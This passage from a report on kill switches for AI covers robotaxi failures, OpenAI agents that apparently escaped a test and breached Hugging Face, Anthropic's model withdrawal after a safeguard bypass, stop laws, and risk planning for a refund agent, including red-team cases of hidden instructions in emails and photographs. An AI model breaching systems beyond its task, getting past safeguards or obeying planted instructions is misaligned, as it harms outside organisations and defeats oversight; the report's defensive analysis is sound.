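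Copies outside the company are a harder problem. A developer that publishes a model's weights can withdraw its own service but can't switch off the copies others have downloaded. Even a company that agrees to delete a model may be unable to prove that it has. Perez describes a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete a face-recognition model it had trained on its users' photographs without proper consent. Everalbum also had to delete the face data and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. An outsider can't easily check such a statement, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise.

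Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that stopping a system on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do", though he thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. Those measures work only if the defenders know where the system is running. If they can't find every copy, they may do better to cut off something all the copies need, such as an account with a particular bank.

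### Two robotaxi fleets

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran her over and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres).

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timing from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

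| Seconds after the taxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision |
| 1.78 | The taxi came to a halt |
| 1.83 | It started to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and saw that it was already moving |
| 5.8 | The software registered that a wheel was slipping and began to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stopped for good |

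Pulling over was a safety feature, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying still after a collision, depending on factors such as the location and severity of the impact. Clearing the lane is sensible after a minor collision, such as one that scrapes a door. The industry calls the resulting stop a *minimal risk condition*, but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Other options may carry less risk.

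The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, too briefly for the remote staff to look. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed their approval before moving again, because its recent sensor data showed that it had probably hit someone. Cruise later recalled the collision software in 950 driverless systems and wrote an update that it says would have kept the taxi where it was. It installed the update on its supervised test cars and said it would update the driverless fleet before returning it to service.

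Ordinary road testing would probably not have exposed the fault. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the expected number of such collisions was at most about 0.5. To find the fault, engineers would have had to simulate a collision that left a person under the car. They are more likely to do that if they treat the stopping procedure as a part of the system that needs its own stress tests.

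During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars caused harm by staying still when they should have moved. Many waited at dark traffic signals for confirmation from overloaded staff. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of a junction and other drivers had to swerve around them.

According to an account by SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, of a hearing that city supervisors held in March 2026, at least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the electrical substation fire that had caused the power cut. In at least 63 instances, people had to retrieve a car by hand.

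The number of stalled cars is less clear. SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both put it at more than 1,500. But *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data. One car could have stopped several times, so fewer cars may have been involved. Waymo attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut, which is plausible but doesn't excuse the blocked fire engines.

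City staff struggled to reach anyone who could move the cars. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The company declined to give supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't judge whether it now has enough remote staff.

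Clearing the cars was also complicated. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others and might have needed to be moved in a particular order. This could be difficult for software that treats each car separately.

A single car that stops and asks for help is usually fairly safe, but hundreds that do so at once can block a city. The refund agent could have the same problem if it refers doubtful claims to clerks. Suppose it normally refers 2% of claims, or about eight an hour, and two clerks can each handle 20 an hour. During a postal strike, it might refer 40%, or 167 an hour. The queue would then grow by 127 claims an hour, to about 1,000 after a working day. Each referral would be reasonable, yet honest customers would wait for days. The retailer should decide beforehand what to do when the queue gets too long. For instance, it could use fixed rules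 to approve the smallest claims and give customers with larger ones a date for their answer.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but it may not help in an earthquake or a flood, when cars could be unsure for other reasons.

As in the Cruise case, a clean-up step after a fault in the refund agent can do more damage than the stop itself. During the fault that grants wrong refunds in 20% of cases, reversing all the refunds from the past hour would recover 83 wrong refunds but also take money back from about 240 customers who were owed it. It would be better to hold any payments that haven't gone out and have someone check the others before reversing any.

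### When the victim stops the system first

Hugging Face itself discovered and contained the attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that software using a language model to sort security signals picked up the intrusion. Staff closed the hole, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They knew that an AI agent was behind the attack, but not which model it used or who was running it. The tracing went as follows:

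| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 | OpenAI's agents were active in Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had detected and contained an intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | An alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems, and it soon began halting the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and the two companies compared evidence |
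| 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

OpenAI took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure, and a week from the activity on 13 July, to find evidence that its own agents were involved. The public learned of their involvement a day later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. By then Hugging Face had gone to the police.

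OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to its later technical report, however, the alert on 19 July concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems when the two teams made contact.

A victim can usually protect only its own systems. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its machines, but on 19 July agents were still gaining access to more of OpenAI's internal systems. Only OpenAI could end the tests, and it had no reason to do so until it knew about the problem.

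Safety measures on other companies' models also hindered Hugging Face. It wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The developer of GLM-5.2 couldn't have switched off that copy. That was useful to the victim of an attack here, but it would be a serious obstacle to stopping an attacker who was running the model.

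The retailer's agent could also cause trouble for an outsider, for example by getting stuck in a loop and sending a courier company thousands of requests about one missing parcel. The courier can block the requests, but it may not know whom to call. The retailer could label every request with its name, the agent's identity and an emergency number. That number should reach a person, but not one of the clerks who will be busy with customers if the agent fails. A caller might be lying, so a report should prompt an immediate check of the agent's recent activity.

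### Commercial reasons to leave a system running

A company that has a kill switch may have good commercial reasons not to use it. The costs of a stop are certain, immediate and easy to count, while the harm it prevents is often uncertain and may fall on people outside the company.

Suppose that pausing the refund agent for an hour costs the retailer $1,000 in overtime and lost sales. If the agent has the fault that pays out $8,333 an hour in wrong refunds, waiting costs far more than pausing. A supervisor who isn't sure whether the fault is real can work out how likely it has to be to justify a pause:

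probability > cost of pausing / loss avoided = 1,000 / 8,333 ≈ 12%

Now suppose the agent has the opposite fault and wrongly refuses $8,333 in refunds an hour. The harm is the same size, but customers bear it. If they eventually recover a tenth of the money by complaining, the retailer keeps about $7,500 for every hour the fault continues. On these figures alone, it would lose money by pausing even if it were certain of the fault. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation could change the result, but they come later, if at all. A trigger based only on the retailer's own losses would miss this fault, so the retailer should count each wrongly refused dollar as a dollar lost.

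Cruise's response to its crash shows how commercial pressure can compete with safety. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors, found that Cruise's leaders knew by the morning after the crash that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian (Cruise, 2024). The company was trying to expand, and its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. They showed journalists a video that left out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

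Cruise kept its driverless fleet running for more than three weeks after the crash. It described the pause on 26 October as proactive, but California had suspended its driverless permit two days earlier. Cruise could argue that the risk was small, at one serious collision in at least 10 million miles, but it completed that estimate only on the day of the pause. Until then, it was running the fleet without knowing how likely another such crash was.

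The delay doesn't seem to have helped the company. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and it cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman thinks its reluctance to admit what had happened made the damage to the organisation much worse. Still, managers deciding whether to stop a system can't know the outcome in advance. If most risky systems cause no disaster in a given week, leaving one running will usually look like the right choice afterwards.

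It isn't clear how often people leave an available stop unused because of money. Perez counted 340 such incidents but didn't record the reasons. Some of those people may not have known about the harm, or may have believed that stopping the system would do more damage.

Companies can weaken these incentives by setting the conditions for a stop before they face a launch date or bad publicity. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". The retailer could also charge the cost of false stops to a central budget, so that being careful doesn't count against the product team.

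Making stops cheaper may help even more. If fixed rules and trained clerks can keep most refunds moving, an hour's pause might cost $200 instead of $1,000. The supervisor could then justify stopping the overpaying agent at a 2.4% chance of a real fault, rather than 12%. A good fallback limits the damage from a stop and also makes people more willing to order one.

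## Who may order a stop

Even a cheap stop with a good fallback is useless unless somebody has the authority to order it. Nobody had that authority in 506 of the incidents that Perez studied. Four parties could stop the refund agent: the clerk on duty, the retailer's managers, the companies that supply the model and the servers, and the government. Each can halt different things and lacks information that another has.

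### The clerk and the managers

The night-shift clerk sees payments as they go out and can halt them all with one button, but may not know why refunds have risen. For example, the marketing department may have announced a generous returns week without telling the night staff.

Suppose the clerk has to ask a manager before stopping the agent, and finding one takes 40 minutes. If the agent has the fault that pays out $8,333 an hour in wrong refunds, the delay costs about $5,600. Pausing the agent unnecessarily for an hour costs $1,000. The clerk should therefore be able to stop the agent first and explain afterwards, under a written rule that protects anyone who stops it by mistake in good faith.

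Managers can halt more than the clerk can, including the exchanges team's copy of the agent and the product as a whole. They also know about the returns week. But they usually learn of a fault from someone else's summary, and they are responsible for the revenue a stop would interrupt, so they are better placed to decide how long a stop should last than whether to order one. Each manager also needs a deputy, because if only the head of refunds can withdraw the product, nobody can do so while that person is on a flight.

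### The developer and the cloud provider

The developer of the language model can cut off the retailer's account or withdraw the model from every customer. The cloud provider can shut down the server that runs the agent's program. Either can act without the retailer's permission if its contract allows a suspension.

A developer can see patterns that no single customer can, such as the same hidden instruction arriving through hundreds of companies' mailboxes. Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate ways around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But the developer sees only what goes to and from the model, so it doesn't know that a payment is half finished at the bank or that 417 customers an hour are waiting for answers.

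A supplier's stop is therefore likely to come without a controlled halt first. The retailer can prepare by programming the payment gate to hold all payments when the model stops replying. It should also ask each supplier when it may suspend an account, how much notice it gives and whom it will call.

### The European Union's rules

Governments can order a stop that none of the companies involved wants. They can also require companies to be able to stop a system, which is mainly what the European Union has done. Its AI Act has the strictest rules for *high-risk* systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. A bank's model for scoring consumers' loan applications is high-risk, but a retailer's refund agent probably isn't, so these rules wouldn't require the retailer to have a stop button.

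Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the developer must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer to give those people the necessary training and authority. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must suspend use if it has reason to believe that the system, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the supplier and the national authority without undue delay.

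These rules require only a reason to believe there is a problem, so a bank would have to suspend its loan model before its engineers had found the cause. A bank that wrongly refuses loans may lose little by waiting, but once the rules apply, it could break the law if it waits.

They don't apply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

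| Kind of high-risk system | Date on which the stop provisions apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as loan scoring or recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |

Even then, the law will leave much to the companies. Perez objects that provisions like Article 14 rarely specify who may stop a system, when, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None of the seven fully covered how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve and when the system may resume.

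### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The United States has no law on who may halt an AI system, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to bring about the withdrawal of two. Anthropic had released the systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Fable 5 went to the public behind *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests.

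Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own accounts give this order of events, in Eastern time:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon told officials that it had found a way around the safeguards; at least five other companies also called, that evening or the next morning |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them |
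| Friday, 1 p.m. | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls |
| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide |

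Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote the letter. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to the models without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The ban took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access less than five hours after the letter arrived.

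Officials gave two kinds of reason for the controls. They thought the bypass gave access to abilities that threatened national security, and one said that models as capable as Mythos had to wait until the government had strengthened its own defences. They also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One told Fox Business that the company hadn't taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted by the privacy association IAPP.

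Anthropic replied that the government had given it no details of the threat. The demonstration it had seen used the bypass to find a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. No tester had found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over a narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

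The two sides even disagree about who could be reached. The official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and unavailable. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A duty officer with the authority to pause a model, and a written record of each request, would have prevented at least this part of the dispute.

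Anthropic's own later tests support its position on the technical question. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the research.

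On that evidence, a pause of a day or two to run those comparisons would have been easy to defend. An interruption of more than 18 days is much harder to justify, though the government may have had evidence it didn't disclose.

Anthropic got the models back online partly by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce".

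The two sides had not agreed on what would trigger a stop. Anthropic is now drafting a trigger with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would probably score low on added capability, because weaker models did the same work, but higher on ease of use. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the supposed jailbreak consisted of the words "fix this code".

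### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks after the order to Anthropic, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill written specifically for such orders. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Lieu said that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law in June.

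The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use. The retailer would be too small to fall under the act, but the act might cover the developer of its language model.

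Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring graded measures, matched to how serious and immediate a risk is. Much like the grades of stop for the refund agent, these are slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving the work to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to take into account that a stop could itself disrupt critical infrastructure.

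A company would have 15 days to report a *covered incident*. The term includes unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The term excludes events during red-teaming or other structured testing.

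The Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order once its secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, had determined that such an incident had occurred. The action ordered would have to be proportionate, from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and report to Congress.

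The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue.

Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an emergency order up to $20 million. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would far exceed the income from leaving it on. One that earns $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day and could afford to pay for a while, but the government could also ask a court to intervene.

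The bill is a poor fit for the events that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The department could argue that the test exemption ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill might still not apply to the unreleased model, since it covers systems that a company offers to others.

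The June order would be hard to repeat under the bill too. The model did what the Amazon researchers asked, which does not look like a loss of control, and nobody had died or lost $100 million. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so it had earned nothing in the previous year unless the department counted it together with older models. The department could revise the definitions of companies and systems each year, but not the definition of an incident.

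The bill also sets no time limit on a stop order and no test that a company must pass to have it lifted. Perez considers this a general weakness of laws on stopping AI, and notes that Anthropic's models returned in stages, based on evidence, in a more organised way than most of those laws require.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to lead their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) lists two competing bills from September: the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would develop standards for controlling agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act.

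### Should the state have this power?

The best argument for giving governments the power to stop AI is that a company may profit from a system that harms other people. Cruise, for example, paused its driverless taxis only after California had suspended its permit. A government can also act against a company that refuses to answer, or several companies at once.

Some AI developers accept this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". Anthropic protested against the June order but said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. *The Once And Future Fable #3* argues that the White House needs the power and deserves some deference in an emergency, but finds its reasons in this case absurd.

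The June order also illustrates the objections. Officials may misjudge technical evidence, especially if they have a day to consider it and depend on a report from another company. A mistaken stop can do a lot of damage. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the withdrawn model. Some were defenders who lost a tool for repairing software. Foreign customers may also conclude that they can't rely on American models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the government had removed the best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

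A government can use the same power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That history doesn't prove that the order was political, and officials had a real report. But Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) attributes the outcome largely to bad relations between Anthropic and the administration. One person familiar with the events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", in which companies wouldn't dare defy the White House. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest and without an order.

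Without a statute, governments can therefore still stop AI systems, but only through laws written for other purposes or informal pressure, neither of which provides a clear threshold or a suitable appeal. This favours a statute, though not necessarily the present bill. The bill rightly keeps orders in force during an appeal, since a harmful system could otherwise continue doing damage until the appeal was decided. But the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order, and the court has no deadline. Requiring a judge to examine the evidence within a few days, while the system stayed off, would be a better safeguard against both mistakes and political misuse.

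The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, as Hale (2026) reports in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*. The headline quotes the argument that other countries would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligent systems created in the United States. A British order couldn't shut down a model on servers in Virginia, but it could stop a driverless taxi in London or a British bank's loan model. The argument is therefore much weaker against a power to stop systems used in Britain.

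Later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law. Until such a law passes, Washington may well be the most likely source of a shutdown order affecting a British company.

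### When the supplier's model disappears

A deployer can lose access to its model even if it has done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this as a continuity problem for businesses, and McEachran advises every organisation to have a plan for it. Anthropic's customers got no useful warning in June. The proposed US law would require the developer to notify users of an order only as far as practicable, and perhaps only after the stop had begun.

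The retailer's fallback has to last much longer in this case than after a fault of its own. In 18 days it receives 180,000 claims, which would take clerks 9,000 hours at three minutes each. If fixed rules approved 60% of them, the clerks would still need 3,600 hours for the rest, or 25 eight-hour shifts every day. A retailer with enough spare staff to cover an afternoon couldn't cover 18 days this way, so it needs a second model.

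An older model from the same supplier is the easiest substitute. The June order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, and a customer could have switched to one of them that evening. An older model wouldn't help if the supplier went bankrupt or lost its whole service. A model from another company covers those cases if it doesn't run on the same cloud provider, but thousands of other customers may turn to it on the same day and slow it down. A model with published weights, running on the retailer's own machines, is the hardest for anyone else to withdraw, but the retailer would have to maintain and secure it without a supplier's help.

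The retailer should test whichever substitute it chooses before an emergency. Instructions that work with one model may fail with another, and limits on refunds matter more during a hurried change. The retailer can reuse the saved claims from earlier stress tests. It could also send the substitute a small share of real claims every day to check that its passwords, connections and spending limits still work.

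The retailer may depend on the withdrawn model in places it has forgotten. The software that translates customers' emails or sorts them by subject may use the same model through another vendor. The retailer should list these products and ask each vendor what it would switch to.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality. If an order is based on nationality, such records might let a company keep a service open to people whom the order doesn't cover. But collecting them from every customer would be intrusive, and excluding staff by nationality could raise legal problems. A retailer whose customers never use the model directly could probably limit the checks to the few employees who do.

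The model may behave differently when it comes back. Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocked more harmless requests and passed them to an older model. This would mostly affect programmers, but the next change might affect how the model handles refunds. The retailer should treat the restored model as a new version, rerun its saved tests and keep the substitute in service until it has the results.

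## Putting tests and stops into a project's risk-management plan

A retailer with a substitute model and a working kill switch still has to decide which test results are good enough for a launch, and who pauses payments if the launch goes wrong. A risk-management plan settles these questions before anyone is under pressure. Most of it fits in a *risk register*, the project's list of hazards, each with its rating, measures and responsible person. The team builds it in six steps:

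1. **List the hazards.** Clerks and red teams are good sources. O'Reilly also recommends searching the AI Incident Database, because a past failure in a similar system is one of the strongest signs that a new one could fail too.
2. **Rate them** by how likely they are and how much harm they would do.
3. **Choose measures.** NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) gives four options: reduce the risk, transfer it to someone else, avoid it or accept it.
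4. **Name one person for each hazard.** A department can't answer the phone at night, and if everyone is accountable, then in practice nobody is.
5. **Accept or refuse the residual risk.**
6. **Review the plan** on fixed dates, and after every incident or major change.

### Why multiplied scores mislead

Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The retailer might use this scale:

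| Score | Times a year | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | Under $100 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | $100 to $1,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 4 | 10 to 100 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 5 | Over 100 | Over $100,000 |

Suppose that, before the retailer builds its payment gate, the refund agent pays about 900 claims a year twice, losing $60 each time. The double payments score 5 × 1 = 5 and cost $54,000 a year. The agent also goes down for an afternoon twice a year, and each outage costs $2,000 in overtime. The outages score 3 × 3 = 9 and cost $4,000 a year. A team working down the list by score would deal with the outages first, though the double payments cost more than 13 times as much.

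Each step up the scale stands for a tenfold increase, so the scores behave like logarithms and should be added. Adding gives both hazards a 6, which is an improvement but still hides the difference between them, because a 3 for likelihood and a 3 for severity can mean anything from $1,000 to $100,000 a year.

Rough estimates in real units, such as "two to eight times a year", are more useful, and they let directors compare the risk from the refund agent with the risk of a warehouse fire. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) recommends describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms for this reason. It announces a draft of Witte's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2026), which covers how projects' risk registers can feed into a risk profile for the whole organisation.

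Multiplying probability by loss can mislead even when both estimates are accurate. A loss of $1.08 million once in 20 years also averages $54,000 a year, but it could bankrupt a retailer that would hardly notice the double payments. O'Reilly uses probability times loss to decide which systems deserve the most testing. It works well enough for that, but the register should still show probability and loss separately.

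### A plan for the refund agent

The ratings below are the retailer's estimates for an agent that only people can stop. The fraud figure already allows for the $200 limit on each refund.

| | Wrong refunds paid | Honest claims refused | Hidden instructions obeyed | Address sent to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating** | 4 a year, $37,500 each | 2 a year, $100,000 each | 6 a year, up to $10,000 each | Once in 2 years, $30,000, and possible danger to the customer |
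| **Stress test** | 10,000 recent claims, including a known share of difficult ones | 3,000 valid claims, varied in tone, language and format | 500 hostile emails, 20 tries each | 3,000 requests about other people's orders |
| **Release threshold** | At most 4 wrong payments | At most 1% refused in any language | Gate blocks every payment outside the limits | No address revealed |
| **Trigger** | 264 refunds in an hour | Fewer than 200 refunds in an hour | Gate blocks 3 payments in an hour | One confirmed case |
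| **Grade of stop** | Pause payments | Hold all refusals | Withdraw credentials and tools | Stop outgoing replies |
| **Fallback** | Fixed rules, then clerks | Clerks decide the held claims | Fixed rules and clerks, with suspect emails set aside | Standard replies without personal details |
| **Owner** | Refunds manager | Head of customer service | Head of security | Privacy officer |

In a real register the last row would contain people's names and those of their deputies.

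Refusing honest claims is the most expensive hazard, at an estimated $200,000 a year, although customers bear nearly all of the cost. This estimate is based on the assumption that such a fault wrongly refuses $8,333 in claims an hour and runs for 12 hours before complaints reveal it. Adding a lower limit to the refund counter would easily catch the fault, because refunds would fall from about 240 an hour to 157. Pausing payments would not help these customers, so the stop holds refusals and lets the agent keep approving claims.

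For hidden instructions, the threshold applies to the payment gate rather than the model, because a retailer that waited for a model that never obeyed a hostile email might never launch. The gate consists of ordinary rules, so the retailer can reasonably require it to block every payment that breaks them.

The retailer sets the threshold for wrong payments so that passing the test gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. A run of 3,000 claims with no wrong payments would meet that standard, but an agent with a true rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, would fail the test about 45% of the time. With 10,000 claims, the retailer can allow up to four wrong payments with the same confidence, and the same agent would fail only about 5% of the time. The larger test takes clerks 333 hours instead of 100, but that may well be cheaper than sending engineers to look for a problem in an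 agent that was good enough.

A threshold is less effective if the team can repeat the test until the agent passes. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 3% chance of passing one test, but about a 9% chance of passing at least one of three. The plan should limit the number of attempts for each version and record them all.

### How findings and incidents change the plan

Suppose the red team hides an instruction in a photograph, and the agent responds by issuing $1,000 in store credit. Credit doesn't pass through the payment gate, so the $200 limit doesn't apply. An attacker with 50 accounts could take $50,000, five times the figure in the register. The head of security would change the entry for hidden instructions as follows:

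- **Rating:** up to $50,000 per attack, until a retest shows that the repair works.
- **Measure:** store credit goes through the gate, under the same limits as cash. Until engineers have built this, the agent can't issue credit.
- **Stress test:** the hostile inputs include photographs, and testers check the credit records as well as the payments.
- **Grade of stop:** withdrawing the agent's tools includes the one for store credit.

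The release threshold is worded as before but now covers more. The marketing department, which runs the credit scheme, also needs to know about stops, because they will interrupt its promotions.

Teams can turn incidents into tests that nobody had thought of. Suppose a courier company rewords its tracking messages, and the agent reads "left with a neighbour" as "not delivered" and refunds 300 people who have their parcels. The retailer should remove the personal details from those cases, add 20 or so to the permanent test set, and run them before every release. It should also write variations for other couriers, because an engineer could fix how the agent handles one phrase without fixing the underlying weakness.

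OpenAI, a much larger developer, describes a *honeypot* test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The test gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, and OpenAI explains how it relates to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The company also identifies which tests it built after training, which is useful because a model may do well on cases like those it trained on and still fail elsewhere. For the same reason, the retailer should keep some of the courier cases away from the engineers who repair the agent.

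The incident may also show that an estimate was wrong. The $37,500 estimate for a wrong-refund fault is based on staff taking three hours to notice it. If they took five, the same fault would cost about $54,000. One slow response doesn't prove that the next will be slow, but the refunds manager should find out why it was slow. The number of incidents in a single year is weak evidence of the average rate. If the true average is four a year, chance alone will produce seven or more in about one year in nine.

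### What an automatic stop is worth over a year

The register can also help the retailer decide whether to pay for an automatic stop. It lists four wrong-refund faults a year. Software that pauses payments when refunds reach 264 an hour would catch 90% of these faults within an hour. It would also make 88 false stops a year, each costing $500 in overtime and lost sales.

| Yearly cost | Human stops alone | Automatic stop |
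|---|---|---|
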